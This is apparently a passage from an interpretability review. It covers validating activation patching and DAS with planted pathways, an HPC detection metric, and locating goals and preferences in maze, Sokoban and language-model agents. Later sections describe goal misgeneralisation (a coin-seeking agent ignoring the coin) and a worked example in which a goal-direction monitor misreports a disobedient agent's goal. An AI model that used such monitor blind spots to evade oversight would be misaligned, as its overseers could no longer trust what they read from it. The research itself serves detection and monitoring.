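Researchers commonly check that an intervention is safe by comparing the patched activation with ordinary ones at the same site. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched and steered activations in Gemma 3 kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and nearly the same length. But most ordinary activations at those positions had a similarity of at least 0.997 to one another, so this measure barely distinguishes even unrelated inputs. The study's better argument is that the activations shifted by similar amounts at several positions, but only the shift at one of them changed the output, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But a dormant pathway that starts at that position would produce the same pattern.

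Other tools also work at the intervention site. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying reward models, labels a distant activation pernicious if the patch has a large effect and harmless if the effect is small. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) trains a diffusion model on ordinary activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards them.

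Liu and Chen used their labels to test how well site distance detects wrong-mechanism successes. They evaluated each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other success. Chance is 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distances, one to the nearest ordinary activation and one to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours, had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and families. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary activations than the other successes were. On agreement, both distances had AUROCs below 0.5 in GPT-2 and Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.62 in the Pythia models.

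Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The mixture of interventions matters because it included mean differences multiplied by up to 5 and DAS swaps multiplied by up to 4. Reversing a score of 0.21 gives 0.79, but nobody studying an ordinary model would know when to reverse it.

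When the researchers included failed interventions, the same distances identified pathway-dominated interventions with scores of 0.53 to 0.84. Distance therefore carries some information about whether a pathway is active, but it loses most of its value among successful interventions, where researchers need it.

### How often DAS took the planted route

Liu and Chen trained single DAS directions on models that already contained the pathways. The table gives the share of successful swaps that were pathway-dominated.

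| Model | Pronouns, first three families | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, first three families | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the pronoun task, DAS relied on the planted units for nearly all its successes whenever the pathways could drive neurons outside their usual activity. IIA reached 91% in GPT-2, and a researcher would have reported a well-localised gender variable. On the agreement task, a smaller share of successes relied on the planted units, probably because the models' own signal for grammatical number is strong and easy to find. That share was much higher in the larger models than in GPT-2, but four models are too few to establish a trend with size.

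Directions learned on the original models, which lacked the pathways, also produced pathway-dominated successes when the researchers added the pathways and scaled the swaps. The shares of these successes on the pronoun task were 39 to 63% in the Pythia models and 31 to 60% in Qwen for the first three families. Some of the swaps were up to four times their normal size, so the figures are better evidence of the danger of overshooting than of a fault in the directions.

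A *restricted* search excluded the original DAS direction and the 32 directions along which activations at the site varied most. It still changed 8 to 26% of pronoun answers in the first three families, and 76 to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. For agreement in the Pythia models, only 20 to 51% of successes were pathway-dominated, which suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

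### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Since the state at the site was a poor guide, Liu and Chen proposed a test of what happens afterwards. *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC) estimates how much of an answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each answer, run the model on ordinary prompts that lead to it. Record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
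2. Perform the intervention and note the answer and its margin, the logit difference in its favour.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp each later neuron to its range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the one before.
4. Divide the margin lost by the model's median margin on ordinary prompts, counting any gain as zero.

If $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\text{LD}_{\Pi}$ is the difference with clamping, the score is

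$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD}-\text{LD}_{\Pi})\big)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}|},$$

with the median taken over ordinary prompts. Suppose a patch favours "she" by 4 logits, clamping reduces this to 0.5, and the median margin is 3. The score is 3.5/3, or about 1.2, so activity outside the ordinary ranges supplied more than a typical margin. A departure that has no effect on later neurons scores zero. The test needs no labels and no knowledge of where a pathway might be.

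The table compares AUROC for detecting wrong-mechanism successes across both tasks and all four models. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to departures along directions in which activations normally vary little. The nullspace test, from Grant and colleagues, isolates the unusual part of a patched activation, adds it to ordinary activations and measures how much the output changes.

| Measure | First three families | In-range |
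|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Nullspace test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for the first three families are less impressive than they look. Liu and Chen call these families a sanity check. In the silent family, clamping switches off the planted units, which is almost how they defined a wrong-mechanism success. The scores are also averages over separate configurations. When the researchers pooled the interventions instead, HPC scored 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-2's pronoun task. Results for individual configurations can be unstable. Running one on different hardware reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the HPC score from 0.86 to 0.76.

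On in-range pathways, the harder test, the basic version of HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A simplified version of an example from Grant and colleagues shows why. Suppose two neurons have equal values in ordinary runs, and one adds its value to the output while the other subtracts it, so they cancel. If the values range from 1 to 3, a patch that sets the first neuron to 1 and the second to 3 changes the output by −2. Both values are within range, so clamping doesn't change them.

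To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen projected each layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest ordinary activations with the same answer before clamping it. For in-range pathways, this raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and 0.85 for agreement in Qwen. The method scored 0.57 on GPT-2's pronoun task and 0.48 on Qwen's, which is no better than guessing. Only 6 of Qwen's 24 pronoun configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

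### Penalising unusual activity after the site

Liu and Chen also used later activations to guide the DAS search. For each answer, they found the subspace that contains 99% of the variance in later MLP activations on ordinary prompts. They then penalised DAS in proportion to how far a patched run's activations were from the intended answer's subspace. Unlike the counterfactual-latent loss, this on-manifold penalty constrains only the activations after the patched site.

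They tried it at one site in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the first three families, the pathway-dominated share of DAS successes fell from 98.5–100% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The search could evidently have found the model's own mechanism all along, but ordinary training had led it to the planted one.

When the search couldn't use the model's own signal, the penalty was much less effective. For the same families, it reduced the success rate of restricted DAS from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways but only from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones. At least 92% of the remaining successes were pathway-dominated. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS did not use them at this site even without the penalty.

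### Suspicious successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for natural cases by applying HPC to the original models and counting successes with a score above 1 as suspicious. They added the name-completion task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching, ordinary DAS and DAS mixed with random directions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task, and Qwen had none.

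Restricted DAS could also succeed without raising suspicion. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded only two directions, the original DAS direction and one other, changed 24 to 33% of answers, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The model may spread the variable over more directions than the search excluded, which is a simpler explanation for these successes than the dormant pathways a researcher might have inferred.

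Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the search excluded one or four of the main directions, about 31% of its successes on agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12 to 14% of its successes on pronouns. These suspicious successes all came from swaps at the last token in layer 20. Ordinary DAS at that site had 2 in 808, and whole-state patching had none. The suspicious swaps drove normally active neurons beyond their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they cannot check the cause without planted pathways. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to it.

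These rates don't show how common the problem is. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three families but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. A rate near zero is therefore good evidence against pathways that push single neurons out of range, but almost no evidence about pathways that use unusual combinations of in-range values. The check also covered only a few simple tasks and, in the two largest models, only every second MLP layer. The ordinary ranges came from the same templated prompts as the interventions.

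HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a patch that works by redirecting attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found many such patches in unmodified models with their route test, and note that off-route effects look like pernicious divergence in the network's behaviour. Their results are compatible with the low rates reported by Liu and Chen, who examined only changed answers, because most off-route effects were too small to change an answer. Neither study measured what share of published localization claims depends on a dormant pathway.

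## Applying the test to a model's goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Alignment researchers want to detect such a goal inside a network before it shows in the network's behaviour. To test a claim that they have found one, they need a high-level model in which the goal is a separate variable.

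Suppose an agent in a maze heads for a coin on some inputs and for the right-hand wall on others, depending on an instruction. Let $G$ be the goal, coin or wall, and let $L$ be the layout of the maze, including where the agent and the coin are. The agent's move is $\pi(L, G)$, where $\pi$ finds the first step of the shortest route. If an interchange intervention replaces only the goal, the move should be

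$$\pi(L_{\text{base}},\, G_{\text{source}}).$$

For example, the base agent stands at a junction and moves right, towards the wall, although the coin in its maze is to the left. The source agent, in a different maze, moves up to reach its coin. In the base maze, reaching the square where the source's coin lay would mean first moving down. Each hypothesis about the site then predicts a different move.

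| What the site holds | Base agent's move after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the agent uses | Right, to the wall |
| The next move | Up, as in the source |
| The location of the target | Down, towards the square where the source's coin lay |
| The goal | Left, to the coin in its own maze |

A single move to the left is still weak evidence, because a patch that just pushed the agent left would have the same effect. The swap has to work in many new layouts, with the coin in every direction, and over whole episodes. The patched agent should go around obstacles and reach the coin in about as many steps as an unpatched agent heading for the coin. That would show that its representation of the maze (its "beliefs" about the layout) and its ability to find routes are intact. When the coin and the wall are in the same direction, the swap should leave the move unchanged.

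### Goals that are the same on every input

An interchange intervention can transfer only values that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) states formally that such interventions check the commuting condition only for states that arise from the network's inputs, which is weaker than checking it for all states.

The test suits goals that vary with an instruction, a persona or the surroundings. If the coin agent heads for the end of the level on every input, no source run has the goal "coin". The predicted behavior is then the same after every swap, so a site with no influence scores 100%, and the correction for unchanged predictions, $(\text{IIA}-q)/(1-q)$, becomes 0/0. There may also be no activation that represents the goal, since the weights could compute a route to the end of the level without representing any alternative. For a goal that appears only in rare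 circumstances, the researcher first needs an input that triggers it.

One response is to set the variable without a source run. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) learn a subspace from a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The researcher can request an answer directly, including one that no prompt in the data produces. This worked for 94.8% of held-out requests, better than swapping in values from real prompts at the same site. The method is useful for control, but if no ordinary run produces the value, the result can't show that the network ordinarily uses it.

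Another response is to take the source run from a differently trained model. A researcher could train one agent to seek coins and another to seek the wall, then swap activations between them on the same maze. This requires several assumptions:

- The two networks use the same coordinates at the site. This is plausible if both started from the same trained model, but not if they learned separately.
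- They differ there in their goals and not also in perception or skill.
- The receiving network can still respond to a goal that it never pursues. If it can't, the swap fails even when the site is right.

Grant's *Model Alignment Search* relaxes the assumption about coordinates by learning an invertible map for each network. One version puts everything relevant to behaviour into a single variable, so a successful swap would not separate the goal from beliefs about the maze.

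Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which share an architecture and a tokenizer. For 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, he copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time. Patching middle layers made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. The controls included patching in random activations, copying a model's activations into itself, and patching from the base model into the tuned one.

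Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated in the middle layers, mainly layer 8. Part of his evidence is a regression that predicts the gain from how much the two models' activations differ at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences there went with smaller gains. Instruction tuning also changes much more than preferences, and the experiment had no high-level model that separated preferences from other things, such as the format of an answer.

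### Goals and plans in mazes and Sokoban

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network whose goal varies. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

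About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels visibly tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' values with those from another maze, then checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that move in 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a good control because it measures how much the swap disturbs the network for reasons other than the cheese's location. The intervention also had no learned parameters, so no search could have steered it into a dormant pathway.

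But the channels hold the location of the cheese, which belongs to $L$ in the high-level model, not to $G$. After the swap, the network still ignored cheese that appeared to be far from the corner, as it does with real cheese. The 40% also counts moves that changed rather than moves that matched a prediction, so it isn't an interchange intervention accuracy. A test of the goal would use a maze where the network heads for the corner as the source, and check whether the swap makes the network head for the corner in mazes where it would otherwise choose the cheese.

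Mini and colleagues came closer to changing the goal by adding and subtracting vectors. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese in the same maze, made the network less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Changing a variable that chooses between two goals should have opposite effects in opposite directions. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so this intervention too may have changed what the network represents about the maze.

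There is better evidence that an intervention can redirect whole episodes in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent always has the same goal, but its plan varies. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They then added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to make the agent take a long route instead of a short one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an intervention that damaged the agent's skill would fail.

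In 200 levels where the agent itself had two routes, interventions with the probes' vectors succeeded 90 to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, and random vectors of similar size succeeded 28 to 34% of the time. In 200 levels where a box had two routes, the probes' vectors succeeded 56 to 81% of the time and random ones 4 to 32%. Success rates varied widely between sets of random vectors, so the random averages are imprecise. Bush and colleagues added vectors, some of them at every step, rather than swapping in a plan from another run. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control a plan, but not that the values the agent ordinarily produces along them would be enough to do so.

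Changing only the next move is much easier. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, edited channels in a Sokoban network of the same design and counted how often the agent took a chosen alternative move. Over 10,000 moves, the score was 99.7% for channels that hold just the next action, 86.3% for those that hold the future paths of boxes, and 53.2% for those that hold the agent's own path. Someone who ranked sites by this score would choose the channels that say least about the plan. (The agent's path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, which lowers the last score.)

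They also tested whether the network relies on the stored plans. Erasing what 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Goals and preferences in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through a grid drawn in text. Probes could recover roughly where the goal square was. The researchers made a second version of the grid by moving either the agent or the goal square, then patched activations between the two versions. They used only pairs in which the best moves differed and the model chose correctly both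 times, so a lack of skill could not explain a failed patch.

Patching a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 attempts, even at the tokens for the altered squares, while patching all layers together always changed it. In a control where the best move was the same in both versions, the move stayed the same all 144 times. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers. But patching every layer is close to changing the prompt, so its success is weak evidence of where the information is. As in the cheese experiment, a location varied across inputs, while the goal itself, to reach the marked square, stayed the same.

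Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, intervened on the same model's last few reasoning tokens before it chose a move. A nonlinear readout at those tokens predicted how decided the model was with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Swapping a small subspace never produced the source's move, while swapping the whole state did so in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

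Adding text had much more influence than patching activations. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. One possible reason is that the model can still attend to its earlier reasoning after an activation patch. The readout also measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured, so there was little reason to expect that site to control the move.

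The strongest steering result comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these values. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.87. They then added the probe's direction at the first task's tokens and subtracted it at the second's. As the steering strength went from negative to positive, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

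The probe was trained on choices, not on the effects of patches, so its training didn't favor a dormant pathway. However, the steering changed activations by an amount the researchers chose. They also patched activations at the token that ends the user's turn and found that this token matters for the choice, but that doesn't test the values that ordinary tasks produce along the probe's direction at the steered tokens. Swapping those values between runs would test them, and this is possible because the model's preferences change with its persona.

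In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) make this distinction between imposing a change and transferring a natural difference. They asked Qwen3 models for a number from 1 to 40. Setting one neuron to zero in Qwen3-4B raised the share of answers that were 17 from 2% to 77% on new wordings of the request. Zeroing any one of 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points, but these neurons were not matched for the size of the change that zeroing made. Huang and Liu say their results do not establish where the model's natural preference comes from.

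The output of a reward model, which scores responses during training, is easier to analyse because it is a single number. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses six probing tasks to measure which kinds of preference reward models represent, but such probes do not test whether the models use those representations. For each component in two reward models, Nadaf compared how much its output contributes directly to the score with how much the score changes after patching the component between a preferred and a rejected response. The rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so the direct contributions did not predict the causal effects. The patches replaced a component's whole output, so they did not isolate a preference such as helpfulness from everything else that differed between the responses.

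### Control, use and monitoring

"We found the model's goal direction" can mean that changing the direction controls behaviour, that the model's own computation uses it, or that monitoring it would reveal the model's goal. Each claim needs different evidence. Changing the direction can control behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model's own computation doesn't use the direction and monitoring it wouldn't reveal the goal.

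To see how, let $g$ be 1 when the agent in the maze pursues the coin and −1 when it pursues the wall. This signal goes straight to the layers that find a route. A side layer has two units. The first, $h_1$, copies the instruction, with 1 for "coin" and −1 for "wall", and nothing reads it. The second, $h_2$, is zero on every input, but the route-finding layers would respond to it. The agent heads for the coin when

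$$g + 2h_2 > 0.$$

The agent obeys on all the test inputs, so $g$ equals $h_1$. Patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a coin run into a wall run changes the side layer from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The sum becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, and the agent heads for the coin. The opposite patch sends a coin-seeking agent to the wall. Both patches work in every layout, and neither changes the agent's representation of the maze or its route-finding. The direction therefore passes every behavioural test based on the high-level model.

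Yet the agent does not use the side layer. Replacing the whole layer with its state from the other run leaves $h_2$ at zero and the destination unchanged. Monitoring the direction also fails to detect disobedience. If the instruction is "coin" but the agent pursues the wall, the activation's projection on the direction is 0.71, the same as for an obedient agent seeking the coin, so a monitor would wrongly report the coin as the agent's goal.

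In this example, whole-state patching and the checks for wrong mechanisms in real networks both expose the false claim about use. Evidence for monitoring has to come from inputs where the goal differs from whatever usually accompanies it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a similar distinction for deception, finding that models' behaviour in guessing games and simulated stock trading could look deceptive without the mechanism that the label implies.

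Even a direction that the model does use may be hard to monitor. When Mini and colleagues moved the real cheese to a chosen square, the maze network went there more reliably than when they edited all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location. A monitor that read only those channels could miss information encoded elsewhere.

Gilg and colleagues' preference direction has a different problem, because its meaning depends on the persona. In ordinary use, it scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 lower than harmless ones, but when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model did not reverse, so the change probably reflects more than the wording of the conversation. This suggests that the direction follows what the current persona favours, but a monitor that took high scores to mean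 "harmless" would be wrong under the evil persona. The original probe's scores also had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences (about 6% of the variance), although the same direction could still steer that persona's choices.
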